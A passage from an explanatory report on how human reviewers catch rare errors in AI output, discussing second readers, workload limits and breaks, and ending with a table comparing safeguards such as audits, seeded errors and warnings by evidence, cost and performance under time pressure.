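A second reader doubles the reading time and adds false alarms, and a third person may have to settle disagreements. The second reader also needs to work independently. If she can see that a colleague has already approved the AI's output, she may anchor on both judgments and check less carefully. When the AI is accurate, a second reader for every case would be expensive, so it makes more sense to use one only for the cases where a mistake could do the most harm.

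Workload limits address time pressure directly. The reviewer from the previous section, who has 500 cases a day and time to check 120, would benefit more from fewer cases than from a better screen. Mitchell and colleagues also propose compulsory breaks, shifts for long-running tasks, and rotation between work with and without AI, partly so that people keep the skills they need to spot an error. These proposals are sensible and based on research into fatigue and automation, but the paper does not test whether any of them raises a reviewer's detection rate. They also take up staff time, which may be why organisations tend to prefer warnings.

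### How the safeguards compare

Most of these safeguards require extra effort from a reviewer who is already short of time. Mitchell and colleagues point out that others, such as audits, breaks and seeded errors, keep working when the reviewer's judgement is failing because they do not depend on it. The table lists the safeguards roughly from best to least supported. No experiment described here has tested any of them with an AI that is wrong only once in 100 or 1,000 outputs.

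| Safeguard | Evidence that it helps people catch errors | Main cost | Under time pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent second reader | Fairly good for rare cancers, though not every experiment agrees | Twice the reading time, more false alarms | Should hold up if the second reader has enough time |
| Explanations that make checking cheaper | Five maze studies | Work to build them | Promising, because they save time |
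| Routing by risk | One large trial, combined with other changes | Confident errors get less review or none | Should hold up, because it shortens the queue |
| Decide-first review | Mixed: people follow less wrong advice but also reject some right advice | Time, and reviewers keep more of their own mistakes | Still helped in one experiment |
| Alerts without reassurance | Four experiments with volunteers | None found | Should hold up, because it takes no time |
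| Accountability for accuracy | One experiment with students; a simple reminder failed | May encourage defensive overrides | Doubtful if people have no time to check |
| Practice with failures | One small experiment, which found more checking | Training time | Unknown |
| Seeded errors | Some laboratory support; more useful for measurement | Extra cases, more false alarms | Still measure detection when people hurry |
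| Strong warnings | Reduced misses only when cancers were common | Untrue of an accurate AI | Unknown |
| Marks on request | Mixed, because people seldom ask | Lost benefit from correct advice | Probably worse, because asking takes time |
| Random audits | No trial; the arithmetic supports them for widespread faults | An auditor's time | Hold up if the auditor is not rushed |
| Workload limits, breaks and rotation | Proposed, not tested | More staff | Workload limits remove the pressure itself |
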